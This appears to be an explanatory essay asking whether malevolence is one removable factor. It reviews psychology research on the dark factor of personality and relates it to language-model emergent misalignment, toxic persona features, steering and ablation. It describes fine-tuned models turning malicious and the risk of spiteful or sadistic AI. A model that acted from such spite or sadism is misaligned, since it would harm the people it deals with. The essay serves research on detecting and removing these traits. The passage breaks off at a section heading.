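# Whether malevolence is one removable factor in humans and language models

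## The question and the terms it needs

Dark traits are personality traits that involve harming or exploiting other people. The best known are psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, sadism and spitefulness. People who score high on a questionnaire for one usually score above average on the others. Some psychologists attribute this to a single underlying tendency, which they call the dark factor, or D. Researchers who study large language models have found something that looks similar. When they train a model further on a narrow set of bad examples, it sometimes turns malicious on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found one internal feature, the toxic persona feature, that strongly controls this behavior.

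Together, the two findings raise the question of whether a developer who wants a model free of spite and sadism has to remove one thing or several. If there is only one, the developer can remove whichever trait is easier to find and expect the other to disappear with it. If there are several, a developer who removes sadism and tests only for sadism may ship a spiteful model.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale, gives a reason to single out malevolent traits from the many ways a model can go wrong. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* starts from the possibility that attempts to give AI systems good goals will fail, and points out that some failures are much worse than others. An AI that is indifferent to people is bad, but one that wants to hurt them could be worse than one that destroys everything of value. So it makes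 sense to work on malice separately, even without knowing how to get the rest of an AI's goals right.

### Spite and sadism

The two words overlap in everyday speech. The definitions here depend on what an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. They distinguish generalized spite, aimed at anyone; vengeful spite, aimed at those the agent believes have wronged it or broken a norm; and group-specific spite, aimed at members of some group. In people, they describe an unconditional wish to severely harm others as rare, similar hostility towards outgroups as more widespread, and the wish to punish wrongdoers as ubiquitous. Spite itself may therefore be more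 than one thing, however it relates to sadism.

The condition "for its own sake" excludes much harmful behaviour. A shopkeeper who prosecutes thieves to discourage theft is not spiteful. A shopkeeper who would prosecute just as eagerly if nobody could ever learn of it, and no thief could ever return, probably is. Human revenge often resembles the second case. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of the psychology of revenge, which reported that people playing economic games retaliated even when they knew they would never meet the other player again. The distinction matters to developers because they may well want to keep deterrence, since an AI that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* states in a footnote that an AI should punish to deter bad behaviour, never because it wants the offender harmed.

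Even mild spite is dangerous. Suppose a conflict would cause each of two parties to lose 10 units. A party that cares only about itself counts a loss of 10 and has good reason to settle. A party that also treats half of its opponent's loss as a gain counts a net loss of only 10 − 5 = 5, so it will fight over smaller stakes. It also values victory more, because the opponent ends up with less. The numbers are invented, but Macé and colleagues describe this mechanism.

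*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, in general or in a given context. This definition doesn't require pleasure, so it includes someone who thinks an enemy deserves to suffer, works to bring that about and finds the result merely fair. It excludes a lot of behaviour that looks cruel. For example, a spectator at a bullfight may simply lack empathy for the bull and enjoy an impressive show, without having come to see the bull in pain.

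In one of Buhler's everyday cases, a person eats more meat than usual in front of a vegetarian, and talks about how good it is, in order to enjoy the vegetarian's distress. Buhler calls this mixture of the two motives spiteful sadism, because the suffering the person wants comes from frustrating a principle the vegetarian holds. Changing the details of the case shows where the two motives differ.

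- The host secretly stirs beef stock into the vegetarian's soup, tells nobody and is content. The guest has a lovely evening. Nobody has suffered, but the guest has eaten meat against a firm wish not to, which is all the host wanted. This is spite without sadism.
- The guest eats a very hot chilli on a dare, quite willingly, and the host enjoys watching the pain. The guest's wishes do not come into it. This is sadism without spite.

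A model could in principle have either motive without the other. But most real acts of cruelty fit both definitions, because people generally prefer not to suffer and making them suffer frustrates that preference. The motives are therefore hard to distinguish by behaviour alone.

### The dark traits and the comment that joined two literatures

Psychologists study spite and sadism as part of a larger group of traits. Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler, who proposed the dark factor, worked with nine of them. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* gives short definitions. Psychopathy is a lack of empathy and self-control, combined with impulsive behaviour. Machiavellianism is a callous, manipulative attitude and the belief that the ends justify the means. Narcissism is excessive self-absorption, with a sense of superiority and an extreme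 need for attention. Sadism is a desire to hurt others, physically or mentally, for one's own pleasure or benefit. Spitefulness is a readiness to harm others even when this also harms oneself. Egoism is an excessive concern with one's own advantage at the expense of others. Psychological entitlement is the recurring belief that one is better than other people and deserves better treatment. Moral disengagement is a style of thinking that lets a person behave unethically without distress. Self-interest, in these researchers' narrow sense, is a desire to advance and show off one's social and financial status. Many studies cover only Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which are together called the "dark triad", or the "dark tetrad" when sadism is included.

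Two of these definitions, those of sadism and spite, differ slightly from the ones above. A person who hurts others for gain can be a sadist under the Copenhagen definition but not under Buhler's. Willingness to accept a loss to harm someone is a good sign of spite, but it is not the motive itself. The same gap appears in the questionnaires. Moshagen and colleagues, for instance, asked participants whether they would sometimes accept a little suffering themselves to see other people get "the punishment they deserve". A person might agree out of spite, sadism or a strong sense of justice. Buhler makes a similar complaint about a common sadism scale, which includes the statement "Watching a fist-fight excites me". Some of the measured overlap between traits could therefore come from items that do not separate them well.

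The dark factor is what the nine traits are supposed to have in common. The researchers who proposed it describe it as a general tendency to pursue one's own utility (roughly, whatever one wants) in ways that harm others, whether by ignoring the harm, accepting it or seeking it out, together with beliefs that justify doing so. On this view, each dark trait is a particular form of this tendency. The next section explains how they derived the factor from questionnaires.

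None of this was about AI. David Althaus, a researcher who has also written about malevolent people in positions of power, made the connection in a comment under the 2023 post on spite. The comment appears in *All of David Althaus's Comments + Replies*, his page on the forum LessWrong. Althaus quoted correlations that Moshagen and colleagues had found among 1,261 people. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across a group. A value of 0 means no linear relation, 1 means a perfect one, and a negative value means that one score falls as the other rises. Spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism, which are high figures for personality questionnaires.

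Althaus inferred from these correlations that if there are reasons, perhaps evolutionary ones, why the traits go together so strongly, an AI with spiteful preferences will probably show other dark traits, and vice versa. Interventions that make AIs less psychopathic, sadistic or Machiavellian would then also make them less spiteful, "at least in expectation". Althaus opens the comment by noting that it is unclear how much we can learn from human psychology about the motivations of AI systems.

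The inference takes two steps, and either could fail. One goes from people to models. If the traits cluster in people because of evolution, it is not obvious why they would cluster in a system that did not evolve. Another commenter under *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* noted that the comparison with human evolution holds only if training includes a phase of competition between agents, which language model training did not at the time. But language models learn from text that people wrote, and the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that they pick up "personas" from it, meaning collections of propensities that are correlated in the training data. If the cruel characters in that text are usually spiteful too, a model could learn both traits together without the pressures that produced the cluster in humans.

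The other step, from correlation to intervention, is as much a problem for people as for models. Most of the confusion about a "single factor" of malevolence starts with this step.

### Three claims inside "one factor"

The claim that malevolence is one factor can mean that the dark traits vary together (covariation), that they have one cause (common cause), or that removing one removes the rest (joint removal). The developer needs joint removal to be true, but questionnaires given to a large group on one occasion directly establish only covariation.

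A child with scarlet fever has a high temperature and a rash. The two symptoms vary together across children, and both are caused by a bacterial infection. An antibiotic that clears the infection gets rid of both, while paracetamol lowers the temperature but leaves the rash. So even when two symptoms share a cause, removing them together depends on whether the treatment acts on that cause or only on one of its effects.

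Across a town, the people who play the most darts may also drink the most beer, because they do both in the pub. But people keep up the two habits for different reasons, so they can give up one and keep the other. Someone whose doctor forbids alcohol can still play darts, and someone with a bad shoulder can stop playing and still drink. Anyone who had seen only the correlation might have predicted that the two habits would stop together.

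Joint removal can also happen without a common cause. A broken leg that keeps the regular at home for two months ends both the beer and the darts. A developer could easily be misled in a similar way. An intervention that damages a model so badly that it cannot write a coherent sentence will remove its spite and sadism along with everything else, but this would not show whether the two were connected.

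Sadism and spitefulness have a correlation of 0.59, so a person who scores one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) below average on sadism will on average score 0.59 standard deviations below average on spitefulness. This describes differences between people, not the effect of treatment. Treatment that lowered someone's sadism by one standard deviation might lower their spitefulness by 0.59 standard deviations, by more, or not at all. Only a study that changes one trait and then measures the other can show which.

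Factor analysis, the method behind D, does not close the gap by itself. It looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many observed scores. In the simplest version each trait score is the sum of two parts:

trait score = loading × common factor + remainder

The factor loading measures how strongly the trait is related to the factor. If the scores and the factor are in standard units and the remainders are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two traits equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. A common factor can thus reduce a large table of correlations to a few numbers. But the calculation uses only the correlations, so the beer and the darts would yield a common factor too. Determining whether a factor corresponds to something in the world that produces the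 traits requires other evidence.

### Terms for the inside of a model

Researchers can at least try to change one trait directly in a language model, which psychologists can rarely do in people. This is the main reason to hope that experiments on models will settle questions that questionnaires leave open.

A language model is a very large network of numerical weights set by training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of examples. It changes the weights, so its effects last. When the model runs, each layer represents the text it has received as long lists of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to compute what to write next. Running the model on different text changes its activations but not its weights.

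An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the output varies, such as how formal or hostile it is. Researchers often find a direction by collecting activations while the model writes hostile replies and while it writes friendly ones, then taking the difference between the two averages. How far an activation lies along the direction is a rough measure of the property.

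A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds directions without anyone specifying them in advance. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and each direction on the list is a feature. Because only a few features are active at a time, people can often work out what a feature responds to. For example, Berg and Lulla (2026) worked with a feature labelled "Manipulation and control" in *Exploitation Without Deception*. However, they note that another language model writes these labels based on when each feature is active, so searching for features by label can become circular. A feature labelled "sadism" may respond to stories about sadists but play no part in making the model cruel.

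Steering tests how a direction affects a model's output. Researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and watch how the output changes. The weights stay the same. If *h* is the activation and *v* is the direction, scaled to length one, steering replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength. Ablation instead removes exactly the part of *h* that lies along *v*, leaving *h* − (*h·v*)*v*, where *h·v* measures how much of *h* lies along *v*. Subtraction with a fixed *α* can overshoot and push a model towards the opposite property. Ablation avoids this, but it also deletes whatever else the model used that direction for, which might include the ability to recognise cruelty in a novel.

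Adding a direction and ablating it provide different evidence on the developer's question. If adding a direction makes a model both spiteful and sadistic, then that direction can raise both traits, but the model may still have other ways of producing either. Ablation is the closer test of joint removal, because it shows whether both traits disappear when the direction is removed from a model that has them. For that test, researchers need a misalignment profile, which gives a separate rate for each kind of misbehaviour. An overall score could fall by half because both traits had halved, or because sadism had vanished and spite had not changed.

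## How a common dark factor is derived from questionnaires

Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler introduced D in *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018). They took 93 statements from existing questionnaires for their nine traits and asked people from German online panels how far they agreed with each one. More than 2,500 people took part across three surveys, according to the University of Copenhagen. The researchers found that all nine traits were linked, even though some of the statements seem to be about quite different things. One was "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there," and another was "I know that I am special because everyone keeps telling me so."

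### What the researchers mean by D

In the definition of D, utility includes money, status, pleasure and a feeling of superiority. Disutility is any material, emotional or physical harm to others.

*Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) connects ignoring, accepting and seeking out harm to others with different traits. Highly psychopathic people may hardly notice that they are hurting anyone, while Machiavellian people may notice and not care. The main feature of sadism is deliberately causing harm, and sadists get something out of the harm itself. A high score on D doesn't require any particular justifying belief. Almost any belief that justifies the harm will do, for example that one's own group deserves more, or that other people are stupid and so deserve to be exploited. Justification is especially prominent in narcissism.

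This definition is very broad. Because satisfaction counts as utility, a man who spends a month's wages on ruining his neighbour's garden is pursuing his own utility if he enjoys the result enough. The definition therefore includes spite, but it excludes very little deliberate harm. D also covers everything from indifference to active malice. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the distinction between the two very important for AI, but a high D score alone does not show which a person has.

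Moshagen and colleagues also define spite and sadism more similarly. Both involve harming others for pleasure, and the main remaining difference is that a spiteful person will accept harm to themselves. The hosts with the beef stock and the hot chilli would be hard to tell apart under these definitions.

### How much of spite one factor can account for

A factor analysis of three traits is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that a single factor accounts for all the correlations among spitefulness, psychopathy and sadism. With the figures that Althaus quoted, the products of the loadings are then:

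spite loading × psychopathy loading = 0.74

spite loading × sadism loading = 0.59

psychopathy loading × sadism loading = *r*

Here *r* is the correlation between psychopathy and sadism. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels the loadings of psychopathy and sadism, which leaves only spite:

(spite loading)² = (0.74 × 0.59) / *r* = 0.437 / *r*

The squared loading is the share of the variance in spitefulness that the factor accounts for. If *r* were 0.60, a value chosen only for illustration, the share would be 0.437 / 0.60 = 0.73, leaving 27% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained share would be 13% if *r* were 0.50 and 38% if *r* were 0.70.

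The factor is whatever psychopathy, sadism and spite share. If psychopathy and sadism are more closely correlated while spite's correlations with them stay the same, the factor must lie nearer to those two and further from spite, so it accounts for less of spite.

Even without *r*, the other two correlations set a minimum for the spite loading. The spite and psychopathy loadings must multiply to 0.74, and no loading can exceed 1, so the spite loading must be at least 0.74. If the one-factor model is right, the factor therefore accounts for at least 0.74², or 55%, of the variance in spitefulness scores and leaves at most 45% unexplained.

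Testing whether one factor explains the correlations takes more than three traits. With three traits, the three correlations determine the three loadings exactly, so the model fits almost any data. Nine traits have 36 correlations but only nine loadings, which leaves 27 constraints that the data can violate. For example, spitefulness correlated at 0.59 with both Machiavellianism and sadism. If there is only one factor, Machiavellianism and sadism must then have equal loadings, so both must correlate equally with psychopathy. Real correlations rarely meet such constraints exactly, so researchers have to judge how large a discrepancy to accept.

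The part of spite that the common factor doesn't explain contains random error, such as careless answers, as well as anything specific to spite. A developer would want to tell these apart, because random error is no reason to treat spite separately. To do that, researchers have to look at the individual statements instead of the total scores.

### The bifactor model

Moshagen and colleagues do this with a bifactor model. It divides a person's answer to each statement as follows:

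answer = (general loading × D) + (specific loading × trait factor) + error

A statement's general loading is the strength of its relation to D. The trait factor is what the statements about one trait still have in common after D is accounted for, and the specific loading is the strength of the statement's relation to that factor. Error is everything else that affects the answer, such as an ambiguous word or the person's mood. Every statement loads on D, but only statements about sadism load on the sadism factor, and likewise for the other traits. The researchers require D and the trait factors to be uncorrelated with one another, so in standard units the squares of the two loadings and the variance of the error add up to 1.

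Suppose every statement has a general loading of 0.55, and every sadism statement also has a specific loading of 0.32. A sadism statement and a spite statement share only D, so their correlation should be 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. Two sadism statements share D and the sadism factor, so their correlation should be 0.30 + (0.32 × 0.32) = 0.40. The additional 0.10 is the evidence that sadism statements share something besides D. If they correlated no more strongly with each other than with spite statements, the sadism factor would have no variance and the researchers could drop it.

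In this example, D accounts for 0.30 of the 0.40 that two sadism statements have in common, or about three quarters. Psychologists call this proportion the explained common variance. It excludes error, so D can account for three quarters of what sadism statements share but only 30% of the variance in the answers to any one of them.

In the bifactor model, the "sadism factor" is what remains of sadism after accounting for D, so it differs from sadism in the ordinary sense. It might be a taste for violence or humiliation that is no more common among generally ruthless people than among anyone else. An alternative, the higher-order model, keeps the ordinary traits whole. In that model, D influences sadism, spite and the other traits, and each of those influences people's answers. Moshagen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models are difficult to distinguish with data, but they consider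 the bifactor model closer to their theory.

### Measuring spite, sadism and D with the same statements

The 93 statements used in 2018 were not ideal for measuring D. About a quarter of them loaded only weakly on it, and agreement was the dark answer in all but ten. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, so they would score high on every trait, and that alone could produce part of a general factor.

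In 2019, Moshagen and colleagues therefore set out to build a better scale. They started again with 184 statements about 12 traits, and reworded about a third of them so that roughly half were reversed. They dropped self-interest from the original nine traits, because wanting success rarely involves harm to anyone, and added greed, self-centredness and two forms of amoralism, one brutal and one rooted in frustration. News coverage of D had brought many people to the researchers' website, where they answered a random selection of the statements in return for their own score. Including smaller groups used for checking, more than 165,000 people took part. They were volunteers curious about their own dark side, so they may not be typical, but they came from over 150 countries.

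In the largest early analysis, 74,477 people answered statements from a pool of 162. One factor accounted for 27% of the variance in the answers, and 13 smaller factors accounted for between 1% and 3% each. In this research, "one factor" therefore roughly means one that is far larger than the others. The result also makes it unlikely that a habit of agreeing explains D, since the large factor still appeared when half of the statements were reversed.

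The researchers then removed statements with low loadings or nearly duplicate content, and fitted a bifactor model to the remaining 118 using data from another 77,218 people. Loadings on D ranged from 0.34 to 0.73 and averaged 0.52. D accounted for 78% of the common variance on average. The researchers then cut the set to 70 statements and tested it on 6,838 people. The table gives the share of each trait's common variance that D accounted for in both sets.

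| Trait | Statements in the larger set | Share due to D | Statements in the final set | Share due to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 12 | 92% | 7 | 100% |
| Machiavellianism | 13 | 90% | 7 | 100% |
| Spitefulness | 11 | 81% | 6 | 100% |
| Narcissism | 10 | 77% | 6 | 76% |
| Sadism | 15 | 75% | 8 | 75% |
| Greed | 5 | 53% | 4 | 57% |

On the final set of statements, D appears to account for all of the common variance in spite and three quarters of that in sadism. The way the researchers chose the statements makes the figure for spite much less impressive, so these results don't establish that a treatment for D would remove all of someone's spite and most of their sadism.

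Moshagen and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that starts with many possible sets of statements, scores them, recombines the best ones with a few random changes, and repeats. Sets scored well if their statements had high loadings on D and a model with only one factor fitted them closely. Sets also scored better if they balanced reversed and ordinary statements, covered a spread of traits, and gave similar results for men and women, different ages and different countries. A statement that measured something specific to spite would have lowered a set's score. The six spite statements that were selected are therefore the ones that resemble D most, so it is unsurprising that they have nothing else in common. Moshagen and colleagues point this out and advise against using the scale to measure single traits.

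The larger set is a better guide, and in it D leaves about a fifth of the common variance in spite and a quarter of that in sadism unexplained. These figures are probably underestimates too, because the researchers had already discarded statements that correlated weakly with the rest. Choosing the statements that best measured D worked against sadism's separate share, but the eight sadism statements chosen this way still had something in common that D did not explain.

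What remains after accounting for D does not have to divide along the boundaries between the traits. The researchers behind D later adopted a model in which each of the 70 statements loads on D and on one of five themes, which replace the trait factors. They report that this model describes the answers better. If so, "spite without D" and "sadism without D" may not be natural ways to divide what remains.

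### Why different statements are supposed to measure the same D

Charles Spearman, who proposed a general factor of intelligence about a century ago, argued that the choice of tests matters little for measuring it. A vocabulary test and a block puzzle require different skills, but with enough varied tests, those skills average out and general ability remains. Spearman called this the indifference of the indicator. Moshagen and colleagues apply the same principle to D, so any large and varied collection of statements about dark traits should measure the same thing.

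The averaging is easy to calculate. If two typical statements correlate at *r*, the reliability of a scale with *k* statements, meaning the share of its variance that is not random error, is approximately

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The 70 statements have an average loading of 0.56 on D, so two of them should correlate at about 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31. The formula then gives (70 × 0.31) / (1 + 69 × 0.31) = 0.97, the value the researchers found. Together, the 70 answers are a good measure of a person's D, even though more than two thirds of the variance in a single answer comes from other things.

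Moshagen and colleagues also selected versions with 35 and 16 statements, because even a fairly short scale can be reliable. They call the three scales D70, D35 and D16.

| | D70 | D35 | D16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with own score about 34 days later | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with D70 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Correlation with cheating | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
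| Correlation with generosity in dividing money | −0.43 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Correlation with paying to reduce a stranger's money | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The very high correlations between the scales are weaker evidence than they look, because all 16 statements of the D16 are also in the D35 and the D70, so the scales partly correlate with themselves. The same overlap affects an earlier test in which the researchers compared D scores from random subsets of their statements with scores from the full set. The agreement in the last three rows is more convincing, because the D16 predicts the same behaviour about as well as the D70 with less than a quarter as many statements.

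The indicators are also interchangeable only up to a point. Moshagen and colleagues say that a psychopathy questionnaire on its own would mostly measure psychopathy and only secondarily D. The statements therefore have to be varied, and someone has to decide which ones to include. The researchers left out four statements about disinhibition, a lack of self-restraint that many psychologists consider central to psychopathy, because these were only loosely related to the total score. That is reasonable if disinhibition isn't malevolent in itself, as they argue. But people who start with a different idea of which traits are dark could end up with a somewhat different factor.

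### What D predicts in behaviour

These results could still reflect how people answer questionnaires, since those who admit to one nasty attitude may be more willing to admit to others. So the researchers also looked at how people behave.

In the cheating task, participants were told they would have to do a deliberately boring job, searching lists of made-up words for particular letters. They could skip it if they tossed a coin twice and reported two heads, and nobody checked the result. The researchers could not identify individual cheats, but because an honest person has a one in four chance of tossing two heads, they could correct their statistics for the expected number of lucky people. If 40 out of 100 people claimed two heads, the best estimate would be 20 cheats, because a quarter of the other 80 would be expected to toss two heads by chance. D, which the researchers had measured ten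 days earlier, correlated at 0.34 with cheating among 498 people.

Another 537 people divided real money between themselves and a stranger. Those with higher D tended to keep more for themselves, with a correlation of −0.43 between D and generosity. The same people then faced nine choices in which they could give up some of their own money to reduce the stranger's money further. The correlation between D and doing so was 0.22, so D accounted for about 5% of the variation between people in these choices.

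Moshagen and colleagues call this last task a measure of sadism, but by the definitions used here it is closer to spite. The participants never saw the stranger suffer. They paid to frustrate the stranger's presumable wish for more money, though some may only have wanted to come out ahead of the stranger. Either way, D is more weakly related to behavior on this task, which comes closest to malice, than to behavior on the tasks where harming others brings an ordinary benefit.

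The correlations with other questionnaires are often much higher. D correlated at 0.65 with self-reported aggression and at 0.32 with self-reported crime. Its correlation with empathy was only −0.31, so D is not just a lack of empathy. The largest, 0.92, was with the belief that the world is a competitive jungle where ruthless people win. This fits the part of D's definition about beliefs that serve as justifications, although a correlation that high also suggests the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing.

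D also corresponds strongly to socially aversive psychopathology, which includes narcissistic and antisocial tendencies (Hilbig et al., 2020). According to PsyPost's *People with dark personality traits see the world as fundamentally meaningless*, researchers who compared D with a range of beliefs about the world found that it was distinctly linked to seeing much of life as meaningless. They took this as a sign that the outlook of people with high D includes more than convenient excuses. Because they measured everything at one time, they could not establish whether the outlook contributes to D, results from it, or neither.

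### D against 58 other traits

If D contains everything malevolent in the dark traits, then once someone's D is known, also knowing their sadism or greed should not improve a prediction of how they treat others. This strong claim, if true, would be encouraging for removing the dark traits together, because any harmful part of sadism outside D would remain after D was removed.

Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences*, tested the claim with a large German sample. At the start, 4,585 adults completed the D scale. About 110 days later, 2,707 people took part in a task with six decisions about dividing points, worth real money, between themselves and an anonymous stranger. In one decision the participant received 85 points whatever they chose, and could give the stranger anything from 85 points down to 15. In others, it cost the participant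 something to be kind. The researchers combined the six decisions into an angle:

angle = arctan[(average given to the stranger − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

An angle of about zero means the person cared only about their own points. A positive angle means they also valued the stranger's points, and a negative angle means they preferred the stranger to have fewer.

To choose the competing traits, Hilbig and colleagues asked four experts to rate 73 candidates for their relevance to such decisions. Two experts were independent of the project, and two were team members who had not seen the data. This left 58 traits and beliefs, including sadism, psychopathy, greed, empathy and altruism. For each one, the researchers tested how much adding it to D improved their prediction of the angle. They used the 16-statement version of D so that a longer, more reliable questionnaire would not give D an advantage.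 They had decided to ignore any improvement below 1.8% of the variance, a conventional threshold for a small effect.

D correlated with the angle at about −0.27 and accounted for roughly 8% of its variance. Adding one of the 58 other traits raised this by a median of 0.1%. Only belief in a competitive jungle passed the threshold, adding 2.8%, and it had an advantage because participants reported it in the same session as the money task rather than months before. D passed the threshold when added to 46 of the 58 traits. The 12 exceptions included Honesty-Humility, a broad trait of fairness and sincerity that some psychologists consider a simpler explanation of the same data.

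This is a strong result, because the claim could have failed 58 times. But even the best combination of D and another trait accounted for only 11% of the variance in how people divided the money, so these questionnaires did not explain most of the differences in generosity. Three of the four researchers had proposed D themselves, and the team did not register its analysis in advance, although it made the data and code public.

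More importantly, participants showed very little malice in the task. The average angle was 32 degrees, with a standard deviation of 11, so someone would have to be almost three standard deviations below average to reach zero, and lower still to show a wish to harm the stranger. Participants varied mostly in how generous they were. The study therefore supports the claim that D is enough to predict ordinary selfishness, but it could easily have missed something special about sadism, because so few participants seemed to want to make the stranger worse off.

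Hilbig and colleagues do not expect D to replace the individual traits in every case. For reckless driving, for example, they expect the impulsiveness in psychopathy to matter in addition to D. Moshagen and colleagues cite earlier research in which all three dark triad traits predicted cheating when the risk of getting caught was low, but only psychopathy did when punishment was likely.

The money task also gave participants no reason for revenge, since the stranger had done nothing to them. The experts therefore rated vengefulness and the readiness to repay harm with harm as irrelevant, and Hilbig and colleagues excluded both from the comparison. They acknowledge that these traits might predict harmful behaviour beyond what D predicts when someone has been provoked, which is when vengeful spite, the most common kind of spite in people, would appear.

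## Rival explanations for why dark traits go together in people

If D causes the dark traits, removing only what is specific to a person's sadism would not change their spite. But the correlations could have other explanations, and under some of them the same treatment would have quite different effects.

### An older trait under a new name

Psychologists built the best-known models of personality by collecting the adjectives people use to describe one another and grouping them into a few broad dimensions by factor analysis. One dimension of the five-factor model is Agreeableness, which runs from kind and cooperative to cold, selfish and distrustful. A newer model with six dimensions, HEXACO, adds Honesty-Humility. People at its low end are deceitful, greedy and pretentious. If D is just the low end of either dimension, it is a new name for an existing trait.

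Lee and Ashton (2004), who developed HEXACO, found among 164 people that Honesty-Humility correlated at −0.72 with psychopathy, −0.57 with Machiavellianism and −0.53 with narcissism. Hodson and colleagues (2018) later estimated its correlation with the common core of these three traits at −0.95. Sadism seems to fit the same pattern. According to Paulhus and Klaiber (2020), all four traits of the dark tetrad are associated with low Honesty-Humility, while their links to the five-factor model are less clear.

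The figure of −0.95 is a latent correlation, an estimate of what the correlation would be if the questionnaires contained no random error. Random error weakens correlations, and the simplest correction for it is:

latent correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

*The dark core and honesty-humility* (Stefanek, Flakus and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 677 Polish participants and more detailed questionnaires. The average of the six dark scales correlated at −0.71 with Honesty-Humility, but the latent correlation was −0.91. With reliabilities of 0.78, the formula would give the same increase, since 0.71 / 0.78 = 0.91. However, the study's method also excludes whatever is specific to each dark trait, so a latent correlation near −1 means that low Honesty-Humility is close to what the traits have in common. It could still differ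 substantially from any one of them. The exact figure deserves little weight because the model fitted poorly on one common index, scoring 0.66 when researchers usually want at least 0.90.

Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, reply that two things can be highly correlated without being identical, as foot length and body weight are in men (0.82). In their four studies, D and low Honesty-Humility had correlations of 0.63 to 0.87 and shared about two thirds of their variance overall. The researchers then looked for outcomes that D should predict better than low Honesty-Humility, or the reverse.

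They expected spite and sadism to be among these outcomes. Someone low in Honesty-Humility will cheat or steal and accept that others get hurt, but the harm is a by-product of getting money or status. A typical Honesty-Humility statement is "I would enjoy being a member of a fancy, high-class casino." D also covers people who find the harm itself rewarding and will accept a loss to cause it.

Horsten and colleagues analyzed questionnaires that 1,261 people answered in 2014, and that 470 of them answered again almost four years later. To predict later spitefulness, the researchers left the spite statements out of D so that it could not predict spite merely by containing it. Low Honesty-Humility correlated at 0.48 with later spitefulness, so it accounted for 23% of the variance (0.48²). Adding D raised this to 43%. For sadism, the share rose from 20% to 28%. Adding Honesty-Humility to D improved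 the prediction of only three of the nine traits: narcissism, psychological entitlement and self-interest.

D had an advantage here because, even without the spite statements, it contained statements about psychopathy and sadism, which are much closer to spite than statements about casinos are. The researchers repeated the analysis with only ten randomly chosen D statements, to match the length of the Honesty-Humility scale, and got much the same result. This rules out questionnaire length as the explanation, but not similarity of content.

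The other differences mostly matched the researchers' predictions. Callousness correlated at 0.86 with D and 0.54 with low Honesty-Humility, while the desire for social recognition correlated at 0.58 with D and 0.74 with low Honesty-Humility. D also had a latent correlation of −0.76 with concern for other people's feelings. This is much stronger than the −0.31 for empathy that Moshagen and colleagues reported in 2019, so the earlier conclusion that D is not just a lack of empathy is now less secure.

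In the one test of actual spiteful behaviour, D was a weaker predictor than low Honesty-Humility. The test used the same task as Moshagen and colleagues, in which people could pay to reduce a stranger's money. Among 313 participants, choices correlated at 0.13 with D and 0.19 with low Honesty-Humility. Horsten (2023), in *Manoeuvering through the jangle jungle*, a doctoral thesis that takes a later correction into account, reports that only Honesty-Humility contributed separately to the prediction and calls this a major limitation. Horsten and colleagues suggest that participants got little satisfaction from harming the stranger because they could not see the stranger suffer, but that should matter less to someone acting out of spite.

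Revenge, which Hilbig and colleagues left out of their money task, may better distinguish the dark core from Honesty-Humility. Stefanek and colleagues found that only the dark core was uniquely related to revengefulness once they accounted for the overlap between the two. But the two correlate at −0.91, so it's hard to tell how much each contributes. The uncertainty about each one's contribution is 1 / √(1 − 0.91²) = 2.4 times what it would be if they were unrelated. Taken alone, Honesty-Humility was related to revengefulness about as strongly as any of the dark traits were.

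The dispute about Agreeableness has followed a similar course. In a study that Horsten reprints, Moshagen and colleagues gave 729 people five Agreeableness questionnaires and found a correlation of −0.64 between D and what the five had in common. A week later, 598 of these people returned to be measured on seven outcomes, including internet trolling, proneness to guilt and cheating for money when given the opportunity. Adding D to Agreeableness improved the prediction of six outcomes, typically explaining an additional 7% or so of the variance. Agreeableness, in turn, added 39% to what D could predict about empathic concern.

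Colin Vize and Donald Lynam objected that these questionnaires neglected modesty and sincerity, and that a broader measure of Agreeableness would come much closer to D. Vize and colleagues had reported a latent correlation of −0.90 between the two. When Horsten and several of the researchers behind D tested the broader measure, it shared only 34% of its variance with D (a correlation of about 0.58 in magnitude). Such a large gap between the teams' results probably has more to do with their choice of statements than with human nature. Horsten accepts that there is no agreed point at which two traits become the same, and suggests treating similarity as a matter of degree.

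Whether the shared disposition is low Honesty-Humility or low Agreeableness, sadism would be only one expression of it, so removing sadism alone would leave the disposition and the other traits in place. The two explanations differ in what treating the disposition itself could achieve. If it is low Honesty-Humility, making people more honest and modest should reduce exploitation of all kinds, but might not reduce a wish to see others suffer. If it is low Agreeableness, treatment might change feelings more than conduct. Scholz (2022) argues in *Beyond low Agreeableness* that Agreeableness mainly covers the emotional side of antagonism, and covers antagonistic behaviour and beliefs about other people less well.

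### Overlap that comes from the measurements

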